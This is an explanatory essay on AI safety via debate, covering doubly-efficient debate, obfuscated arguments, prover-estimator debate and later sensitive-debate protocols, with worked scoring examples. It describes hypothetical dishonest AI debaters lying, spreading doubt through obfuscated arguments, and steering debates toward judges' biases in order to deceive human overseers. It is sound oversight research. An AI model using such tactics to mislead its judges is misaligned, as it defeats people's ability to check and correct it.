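The theorems of 2018 and 2020 assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but obfuscated arguments are a problem because real debaters have limited computing power. In November 2023, Irving returned to the theory with two colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), they looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power is certain, or at least likely, to win.

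In a "doubly efficient" debate, both the honest debater and the judge can do their jobs with limited computation. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater should need only slightly more than T steps to solve it and defend the answer, and T may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The judge should need far fewer steps, ideally with a fixed number of human judgements however large T gets. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power. Debate rules that meet these requirements make it harder to lie than to refute a lie, which in 2018 was only a hope to be tested by experiment.

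### Halving a million steps

To illustrate the paper's warm-up protocol, suppose that carrying out a fixed set of instructions for 1,000,000 steps answers some question. The computation's state at any moment is everything one would need to write down to stop and resume later. One debater claims that the answer is yes and supports this by giving the state after 500,000 steps. The other debater, who says the answer is no, picks the half it says contains a mistake. If it picks the first half, the first debater has to give the state after 250,000 steps, and the debaters keep narrowing the disputed part this way.

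Twenty halvings can reduce a computation of up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps to a single step. The judge checks that each of about 20 states is a possible state of the computation, and that the last disputed step follows the instructions. For a computation of T steps, the number of states is about log₂ T, so a computation a thousand times longer adds only about ten.

An honest first debater runs the computation once and looks up the states it needs. An honest second debater reruns the disputed stretch each round, which takes at most a million steps in the first round, half a million in the next, and fewer than two million in total. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because its opponent can compute the true state and detect any false one.

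Obfuscated arguments can't arise here, because the honest debater can find out which half is wrong by running the computation. The theorem assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to do this.

The judge still has to read 20 complete states, which is a lot if each one is as long as a book. Cross-examination avoids this. The first debater writes out all million steps, the second names one step it considers wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, use "cross-examination" to mean both questioning separate copies of a debater and letting the judge skip most of the transcript. With a language model, a separate copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed.

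### Why one AI system is not enough

Complexity theorists already had methods that let a weak judge check the work of a single powerful, untrusted prover. Those methods need a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as a black box, or oracle. A protocol can send it a question and get a yes or no, but has no access to how it reached the answer. The main theorems about single provers no longer hold when computations can query an arbitrary black box.

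Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give an intuition for why a second debater helps. If a computation queries the black box many times and the result depends on every reply, a judge with only one prover has to check every reply. A second debater spares the judge this work by pointing to the false reply.

Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. The point about equal ability is a weak objection to doubly-efficient debate, because the honest side beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power as long as it has enough for its own share of the work. The point about truthfulness is fair, because the theorem proves that an honest winning strategy exists, not that training will find it.

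### When people give different answers

Two people may disagree about whether a study is badly flawed, so a black box that always answers a given question the same way is a poor model of human judgement. The paper's main theorem instead uses a random black box, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When the first debater reaches a study, it has to estimate what share of people would call that study clearly flawed, say 75%. The debaters then draw a random number to decide which answer the rest of the review will use. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. That is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.

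The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is, but a debater who saw the other number first could choose its own to control the result. Cross-examination prevents this because the numbers come from separate copies that can't communicate. At any step, the second debater can stop the debate by claiming that the stated probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that one question and compares their answers with the stated probability. If the second debater never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

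A liar could still try to distort a very large number of estimates, each by too little for anyone to notice. The theorem rules this out with a Lipschitz condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every human probability by at most some small amount δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K times δ. When K is small, even many small distortions together can change that final probability only slightly.

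Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics about a population. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. These errors change the expected share of yes answers by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But they give the wrong result about 43% of the time for whether an odd number of people said yes.

Many careful arguments are closer to the second statistic. Take a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold. If the share of people who accept each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that every step is accepted in a run falls from 100% to about 37%. For such a chain, K is roughly 1,000, and the work the debate requires grows with the square of K.

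### The bill

The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors. S is the size of a state and l is the length of a question to a human.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed human answers | T log T | S log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination, fixed human answers | T log T | l log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination, random human answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | proportional to K² |

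The honest debater always wins when human answers are fixed. When they are random, an honest debater defending a correct "yes" wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest debater defending a false "yes" wins at most 40% of the time. The arithmetic in the proof supports these bounds, giving about 63% and exactly 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the right result more likely. If each debate gives the right result 60% of the time, the majority of 41 debates is right about 90% of the time, which is the standard Barnes and her team had set for human judges.

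The amount of human judgement needed is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. When the second debater objects, the judge takes 192 × d² × ln 100 samples of human opinion, where d is 150 times K, rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 19.9 million human judgements of a single step, or twenty times as many as people would make if they did every judgement in a million-step computation themselves. Debate therefore saves human judgements only when a computation needs more than about 20 million of them. A sharper standard estimate of sampling error would cut the figure to about 3.3 million, and a practical system would surely settle for a looser check. For the 1,000-step chain, the original formula gives about 20 trillion judgements.

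People would supply these judgements only during training. Afterwards the two models would still debate, and users would trust the first model's answer unless the second pointed out a flaw. Even during training, the debaters predict what people would say rather than consulting them. The theorem assumes that they can make these predictions very accurately, but not that they report them honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

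*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the main theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify. The proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each side asks, but not the other computing resources required. Its constants differ from the published ones, and the paper advises trusting the Lean constants if in doubt.

### The AI's route and the human's route

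All these figures depend on T, the number of steps that a person could judge. The honest debater must be able to write out its whole case in such steps, so people with enough time and patience could check it without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a key requirement, and limitation".

A model may reach an answer by a much shorter route than any argument a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post about follow-up work, distinguishes the steps an AI system can judge from those a human can. Suppose training has given a model efficient shortcuts for some kind of problem, and justifying them to a person would take an argument as long as the training data. The model can answer quickly, but the theorem guarantees only a debate in which the computation required depends on the length of that argument.

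The post argues that a human-judgeable version always exists, based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that any reasonable computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so if the thesis is right, people could follow the AI's reasoning in at most polynomially more steps. But a polynomial slowdown can mean raising the number of steps to the hundredth power, which would turn a ten-step argument into one of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

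In the comments on a summary of DeepMind's safety research, a reader and Shah, by then one of the leaders of DeepMind's safety team, discussed a related case. In it, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't, and is impressed when the box powers a small device. Shah replied that the debate would be about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time, and that the claim could be split until it came down to an experiment. The reader objected that this takes concepts the boss lacks, such as entropy. Shah doubted that any of a debater's concepts would stay beyond judges who had unlimited time and explanation, and wanted to improve AI systems in stages so that the gap stayed small. This is a reasonable argument that some version of the debater's case can be judged by humans,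 but it doesn't show that this version is short enough for a debater to write.

### Putting recursion back

The obvious remedy is to let the debaters work with the short version and expand only the part they dispute. Suppose the model's argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps that a human can judge. Writing out every justification would take a million steps. If the second debater picks one step to expand, the first debater has to write only 2,000 steps in total. With three levels, the debaters handle 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

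To represent obfuscated arguments, the post adds a second black box for what the debaters know. It can answer some questions that people can't, but it can also return "I don't know". If neither debater knows the answer to any of the 1,000 steps, a dishonest debater can make up answers, and its opponent has to expand every step to find the wrong one. That takes a million steps again, so recursion doesn't reduce the number of steps.

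The post proposes letting the honest debater expose the bluff. In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, the liar claims to know that certain ranges contain none. The honest debater could multiply two primes it has chosen, so that it already knows the answer, and ask a fresh copy of the liar the same kind of question about the product. If the copy can't answer, the honest debater may make this new problem the subject of the debate. Otherwise, the honest debater has to go back to choosing a step in the original argument.

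For this to work, the honest debater must be able to make up problems with a hidden solution that the other side can't tell from the real ones. This is impossible for some problems, such as finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce one prescribed output. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output, so the honest debater can't prepare a solved example either. If any output may serve as the target, it can choose an input first and use the output that results.

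A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could notice that it lacks the secret factors and say it doesn't know. The researchers would then have to show that the invented problem and the real one are about equally hard, but according to the reply under the post, they didn't know how to formalise this. In the same reply, a different protocol with better properties was described as "coming soon". The group's next published protocol, in 2025, was prover-estimator debate.

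Another exchange under the post was about how often the problem would come up. One commenter suspected that obfuscated arguments are possible only in particular circumstances, which researchers might learn to recognise. The reply was that weak forms are probably common, because whenever someone asks for the best of something, a debater can offer the best it has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up something better. In most such cases the opponent can win if it gets more computing time, so one can test whether the verdict changes depending on which debater has more. Factoring is harder to deal with because there are hardly any intermediate results between finding a factor and finding nothing.

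### What the result changed for debate's proponents

Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that debaters with limited computing power can justify trust only in MA, and doubly-efficient debate doesn't raise that limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned the informal suggestion from 2020, that debaters write out their full arguments, into a theorem and showed that the judge needn't read those arguments. In the most general form of doubly-efficient debate, the first debater proposes a solution, writes out a justification and defends it step by step. The theorem covers problems in MA, with human judgement added as a black box, as long as the computation that checks the justification meets the Lipschitz condition.

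This answered part of the 2018 worry about imperfect play by defining a set of problems on which a debater with limited computing power can win honestly, whatever its opponent does. But on these problems the honest debater never has to search for a flaw that it lacks the computing power to find, so the result gives no reason to think that obfuscated arguments are rarer or weaker than Barnes and Christiano believed.

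The proponents acknowledged these limits. When he announced the Lean proof, Irving (2023) wrote in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that the paper was "just a baby step", and he expected later results to need additional black boxes for machine heuristics that humans lack. The slides for the ICML talk by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list obfuscated arguments as future work, along with the danger that debaters will exploit questions human judges systematically get wrong. In August 2024, DeepMind's safety team wrote in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* that the result was "not quite yet what we want", because the honest debater's effort depends on the length of the human-judgeable argument and not on the AI's own.

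Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) later described giving up recursion as "a significant sacrifice" in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their example, one AI system submits a large change to software and a second system reviews it. Under the doubly-efficient rules, the first system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism before the reviewer had made any.

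## Does prover-estimator debate solve the problem?

Doubly-efficient debate avoided obfuscated arguments by making the first debater write down its whole case. In June 2025, the same researchers proposed bringing recursion back with *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which they presented as a protocol that rewards honesty even when both AI systems have similar computing power. The honest side only has to say accurately how unsure it is, whereas in earlier recursive debates it had to find the flaw in a bad argument.

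### The rules

The debaters have different jobs and go by the names Alice and Bob. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, starts by saying how likely she is to be right. A round then goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim.

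Bob's probabilities for different subclaims can depend on each other. Suppose Alice needs ten subclaims to be true, and Bob is sure that exactly one is false but has no idea which. He can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say there is no chance that all ten are. If he had to treat the subclaims as independent, the same probabilities would imply a 35% chance that Alice is right.

In every round except the last, the judge compares the probability Bob gave the current claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its subclaims. In the last round, a person decides whether the current claim is true, and the judge compares Bob's probability with the person's decision. Alice gains points if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses points if it is in the opposite direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

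Let p be Bob's earlier probability and p′ the new one, which in the last round is 1 or 0. Let s be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In round k she scores

rᵏ × s × (p′ − p)

The constant r makes each round count for more than the one before. In the paper, Alice also receives a small opening prize, which on average equals the probability Bob first assigns to her answer. Without it, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob would score nothing, because there would be no gaps to predict.

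### Three rounds with r = 10

With r = 10, the three rounds have stakes of 10, 100 and 1,000 points. The table shows Alice's score against three different Bobs when her answer is correct and she has a good argument for it.

| Stage | Stake | Bob is truthful | Bob lies, then comes clean | Bob lies to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prize | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Round 1 | 10 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
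| Round 2 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Round 3, human verdict | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Alice's total | | 1 | 77.4 | 697.4 |

Both lying Bobs open by giving Alice's answer 40%. She says this is too low and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob's estimates for these imply only 10%, which is 30 percentage points lower instead of higher, so she loses 3 points. She then picks a true subclaim that Bob put at 20%. If he stops lying now, his next estimates imply 100%, and she gains 80 points. If he keeps lying, his estimates still imply 20% and nobody scores. Alice then picks another true subclaim, which he put at 30%, and gains 700 points when the person says it is true.

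The argument for completeness is that a lying Bob must eventually either return to the truth or face the human's verdict, and by then more points are at stake than he could have won in all the earlier rounds. In this example, he could win at most 110 points in the first two rounds, while 1,000 are at stake in the third.

### Why a lying Alice gains nothing

Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and she obfuscates by splitting it into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob assigns a probability of 0% to her answer and 90% to each subclaim, linked as described above. These probabilities are consistent, so nobody scores in round 1 and Alice gets no opening prize.

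Alice picks a subclaim and splits it into ten again. All ten parts are true unless the subclaim is false, in which case one of them is false. Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his earlier estimate of 90% for the subclaim. Alice then picks one part, and a person judges it.

If Alice says that 99% is too low, she gains 10 points in each of the 99 debates out of 100 where the part is true and loses 990 in the one where it is false, so she averages zero. If she says "too high", the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero. In the older game, where her opponent had to pick the false part, she would have won 99 debates out of 100 with this argument.

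Alice is like someone betting against a bookmaker who knows everything she knows. Neither of them can predict the winner, so at fair odds she can't make money on average.

The general proof shows that a suitable Bob always exists. It starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice could run a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, on average over many questions, the construction shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It repeats this until no such test remains. This kind of correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many shifts it can take. The finished Bob is therefore a program of limited size that uses Alice's own abilities.

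Nobody could train Bob this way, because each correction uses the true answers, and in the cases that matter nobody has them. The limit on his size is also generous. It is proportional to

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n the length of the question, d the number of times Alice splits a claim, and η the average score a lying Alice may still pick up. With three subclaims per round, 2³𐞥 is 512, and with ten it is about a billion. In the three-round game with ten subclaims, holding her unearned score to a hundredth of the opening prize takes the bound above 10²⁰ calls for each symbol in the question. This is only an upper limit, and a trained model might produce good estimates far more cheaply. But the theorem's promise that Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's hides very large constants.

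A reader of the announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes they have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating any gloomy-sounding claim as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate toward ones where people's answers contradict each other. Bob would then lose points either for disagreeing with people or for contradicting himself. Irving called this "a big issue". He was particularly worried about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

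### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

The completeness argument assumed that Bob's lie would eventually show up as a large gap. Bob can prevent that if Alice's argument is fragile.

Suppose Alice is right, but her argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Bob gives her answer 0% and says that exactly one step is false, though he can't tell which. He gives each step 99.9%. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gets nothing from the opening prize or round 1. She picks a step and correctly says that 99.9% is too low. If Bob then tells the truth, she gains 100 × 0.001, or a tenth of a point. If the step splits into another 1,000 and Bob does the same again, he is wrong by only one part in a million when the person gives a verdict, and Alice gains a thousandth of a point. Bob would have given up a whole point by telling the truth from the start, so he does better by lying.

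Bob's lie is the same thing he would say honestly about an obfuscated argument. The scoring cannot distinguish a justified vague doubt from an unjustified one, and Alice scores almost nothing in both cases.

The researchers therefore require the honest Alice to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates for its subclaims. A revised version of the paper measures this stability with a number, ρ. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. For the chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, since errors of 0.1% can completely overturn the conclusion. Mathematicians call this number fractional block sensitivity, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses it to work out the limits of recursive debate.

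The revised paper uses drug trials as its example of a stable argument. Two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Her claim is false only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong. Bob can't deny it without being at least 25 percentage points off about some of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

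If the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, Bob can't escape the penalty for lying by making his error smaller each round, because he can shrink it by at most a factor of ρ at a time.

Unstable questions also come up outside mathematics. One reader gave the example of whether the largest person alive is male. If men and women were about equally likely to be the larger of a random pair, a tiny change in the estimated probability could reverse the answer.

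### Can independent evidence supply stability?

The first version of the paper described one way to make an argument stable. If each basic claim has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace the claim with a majority vote over that evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea to show how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. If Bob independently lowers the probability of each from 100% to 80%, the chance that all ten hold falls to about 11%. If each subclaim instead has 25 independent pieces of evidence and counts as true when at least 13 hold up, then even when Bob lowers the probability of every piece to 80%, the chance that all ten subclaims hold is still about 99.6%.

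The calculation depends on the evidence being independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could tell whether they are independent, and they left the question open. Twenty-five studies that all use the same faulty instrument provide little more evidence than one study. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note by a newcomer to the subject, even a small correlation limits how much the evidence is worth. If the errors in every pair of pieces have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces, and checking the pieces one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

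The revised paper does not use the majority-vote construction, and under its definition of stability the construction no longer helps with an argument of this kind. The definition treats Bob's error on each piece separately, so he can claim that pieces fail together. He can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false because 13 of its 25 pieces are bad. He then needs to give each piece only about a 5% chance of being bad, and the probability of Alice's conclusion still falls to zero. Without the extra evidence, he would have needed an error of 10% on each subclaim. Slack in the argument itself does help under the revised definition, as in the drug example, where the conclusion never needed every study to be right.

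### What training would have to achieve

The 2018 proposal relied on a Nash equilibrium, but the new theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Alice commits first, and she needs the strategy that does best against Bob's best response. The order matters because the proof tailors Bob to a particular Alice and lets him use more computing power than she does.

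In training, this means updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he adapts to her current strategy before she updates again. Otherwise she can score by exploiting his bad estimates. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this kind of training on small language models in *When Debate Fails*, but it did not produce truthful reasoning.

The theorem's conditions are strict. With r = 10, three rounds and a tolerance of 1%, it guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium. For this guarantee to apply, on all but one question in 100,000, she must have a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. Training must also bring the players close to a true equilibrium, to within 1/100,000 of the final stake. The theorem may hold under looser conditions, but nobody has proved this.

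According to the paper, developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average score. If she can't find stable arguments that she knows how to defend, her score falls below a known threshold. This makes the protocol safe to try on questions where nobody knows if stable arguments exist. But a high score against a badly trained Bob doesn't show that Alice is right.

### Barnes, Pfau and Irving disagree about the update

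Barnes commented under the announcement that she was "really impressed by the technical work" but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims recursively. She also found the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, asked Barnes why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that these arguments need only threaten completeness, and that the result should significantly change those people's views. He suggested that Barnes might have known this all along, or might think that proving a small Bob exists is too weak a result to matter in practice.

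Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it did not rule out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples in that post.

Irving had already replied to her first comment with "I agree with this!" According to the announcement, the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

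We can test Barnes's claim about the 2020 examples on RSA-2048. Suppose Alice falsely says that the number has no prime factors smaller than itself, and splits the range of possible factors in two. Bob assigns a 50% probability to her claim about each half and 0% to her overall answer. The protocol handles her false claim well, because she gains nothing on average and Bob doesn't have to factor the number.

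If Alice instead says truthfully that the number has such factors, she defends her answer with a primality test and a proof that the test works. Suppose she splits the proof in two, then splits each part again, until it is ten levels deep and has 1,024 final steps. Every step has to hold, so both halves must hold at each split, and ρ is 2. According to the paper, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to detect that honesty has an advantage, which here is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the 2020 logic tree, an honest debater guessing at random reached the false step once in 1,024 debates. Barnes was therefore right about arguments of this shape, for which the new protocol is no faster than guessing.

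If an argument splits each claim into three and needs only two of the three to hold, ρ is 1.5 when all three are true. Ten splits produce 59,049 final claims, but training would need only about 58 debates (1.5¹⁰). If all three parts had to hold at every split, ρ would be 3, and training would need about 59,049 debates (3¹⁰).

Stable arguments are very similar to the robust arguments Barnes and Christiano had already thought random checks could verify. If Alice's claim about the drug were wrong, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would be flawed, and ten random checks would find a flawed one at least 94% of the time. So the protocol doesn't greatly expand the set of arguments people can trust.

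Pfau still had a point about soundness. In the older recursive game, training would have rewarded a debater for learning to obfuscate. Under the new rules, a debater gains nothing on average from obfuscation as long as Bob can keep up with the prover, even if the judge doesn't recognise it. People who mainly feared that debate would train systems to deceive their judges therefore have reason to be more confident. The result is only a small step towards Barnes's own goal of access to everything a model knows.

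### What changed in the revision

Barnes believed the researchers would change the title in the second version. The paper still has its original title, but the mathematics changed, and the researchers thank Barnes in the acknowledgements for "good probing on the stability requirement".

Barnes read the first definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. On that reading, it excluded any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof. The revised definition excludes no argument outright. An argument that splits each claim into q parts always has a ρ of at most q, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one of the parts does. Fragile arguments are now allowed, but they can take as much work as checking every final step.

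The revised paper says that its protocols "circumvent" the obfuscated arguments problem. It also says that the protocol can't accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the correct answer, which was Barnes's main point. One suggestion for the future is to make debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

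### Two kinds of hope

In the same exchange, Barnes listed the ways obfuscated arguments might not matter. The first is that they might rarely come up in practice, for either of two reasons.

Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct. A liar has to spread the doubt over many steps without revealing where the flaw is, and Barnes thought it "definitely plausible" that her own 2020 method for doing this fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had made a similar argument about one of the hardest examples, a model that learns to translate a language from text in that language alone. The model can't justify its translation by pointing to a dictionary or a parallel text, but a liar might also struggle to invent a false translation that doesn't soon contradict itself.

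Alternatively, a short, stable argument may usually exist for whatever the debaters know. Barnes thought counterexamples, such as translation, were easy to find, though they might be rare. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics. Relying more on independent lines of evidence would have made their arguments more stable.

She added that a shorter argument does not need to be as stable, because what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying. Irving pointed out that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Without this condition, an algebraic trick could rewrite any problem as many claims that support one another. The argument would be stable in theory, but no real debater could answer its claims.

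Barnes's second hope is for a protocol that can recognise obfuscation by checking whether the debaters could tell which part of an argument contained a flaw, if there was one. They could do this for the proof about the primality test, because they have mathematical concepts for quickly judging whether a proposed lemma is right, but not for the ranges that might contain a factor. The 2024 scheme of testing a debater on invented problems with hidden solutions was an attempt at such a protocol, but its inventors couldn't make it work. Prover-estimator debate doesn't try to recognise obfuscation, since its scoring depends only on the probabilities Bob states, not on whether he could have found a flaw. Barnes noted that even a protocol that could recognise obfuscation would miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

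Prover-estimator debate therefore depends on the first hope, specifically that honest arguments are usually stable. No theorem establishes how often they are. Pfau considered this a priority to study and suggested a set of test questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof of X, so checking the logic wouldn't settle the question, and the debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

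## What is the most a debate protocol can guarantee?

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only if the honest side has a stable argument, and nobody knows how often it does. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that no protocol that relies on black-box judgement can avoid this condition. Black-box judgement means asking people for verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them. They also described a simpler protocol that gives the strongest guarantee this limit allows.

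Li, Xun and Chen had already found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the July 2026 revision. The theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of each subclaim's probability given the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. So for about a year, the formal case for prover-estimator debate was weaker than it looked. The new protocol relies directly on the corrected measure of stability, ρ.

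### Checking an argument by its shape

The debaters are still Alice and Bob, but Bob has a different job. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her judgments about the subclaims must imply her claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as "the claim holds if most of these papers support it".

If Bob then shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of her argument, and she has to defend it in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

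Suppose an AI system has done some social science research, and Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified because most of the published papers on the subject support it. There are 99 papers, and she says that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption. If she is wrong that a majority do, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one.

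If Alice claims support from only 50 papers, one false claim overturns the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | False claims needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. To calculate it, give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative. Choose the weights so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

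ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over B ≥ 1 for every set B of errors that would reverse the conclusion

With 66 papers, reversing the conclusion takes 17 errors, so a weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With exactly two-thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ is 4, as it was for the drug trials.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her errors form one of the sets B, so their combined weight is at least 1, out of a total of ρ for all the subclaims. Bob therefore picks one of her errors with probability at least 1/ρ, which completes the proof for a single round.

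The weights can differ. Suppose Alice's conclusion also depends on the subclaim that the 99 papers are about the right assumption. An error in that subclaim alone would reverse the conclusion, so it needs a weight of 1. Adding it raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob uses about a fifth of his checks on it. A single critical step therefore adds little to the total work.

When every step in an argument is critical, an error in any one of the q steps reverses the conclusion, so each step needs a weight of 1 and ρ equals q. Bob can only pick a step at random.

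### Three rounds, and a thousand steps

When Bob picks a false subclaim, Alice has to defend it in the next round, where he again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. After d rounds, the probability that he has caught her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is at least 1 in 64. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the tree for three rounds has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

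The comparison between 64 and 970,299 makes the protocol look slightly better than it is. A lying Alice can still win 63 debates out of 64, so one debate does little to discourage her. Developers would have to repeat the debate on the same question and reject her answer if she loses even once. They would need 293 debates for a 99% chance of catching her. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, so the protocol still greatly reduces the number of judgements required.

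When an argument needs every step to be true, the protocol makes it no easier to check. For a chain of 1,024 steps, ρᵈ is 1,024 whether Alice splits the chain into single steps all at once or halves it repeatedly over ten rounds, so the 2020 logic tree is as hard to check as it was then.

The new rules still don't distinguish a long, sound chain of reasoning from an obfuscated one. If developers set the limit for ρ at 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents a claim as ten steps that must all hold, even if every step is true. Li and his co-authors consider this a natural restriction when the steps depend on imprecise human judgement. The restriction is harder to accept for a mathematical proof, where every step must hold and people can judge each one quite precisely.

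### What the new rules improve

The 2025 theorem limits how much a lying Alice can gain on average over many questions. The new theorem applies to each question separately, and the only randomness comes from Bob's choices.

The older result also needed a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob is designed to respond to one particular Alice. Under the new rules, an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, whatever Bob does, and Bob has one fixed strategy that catches any lying Alice with the stated probability. Li and colleagues call these dominant strategies and expect training to find them more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

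Bob's work is also simpler. In the 2025 proof, he needs a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims, so the limit on his size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, or about 10⁸⁹ for 99 subclaims. Now he only has to find the weights. This can be difficult for an irregular argument, since any combination of errors might reverse the conclusion, but for a majority vote one can do it by hand.

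Alice still has to find a stable argument and know the answers to its subclaims, so the new protocol covers the same questions as the old one.

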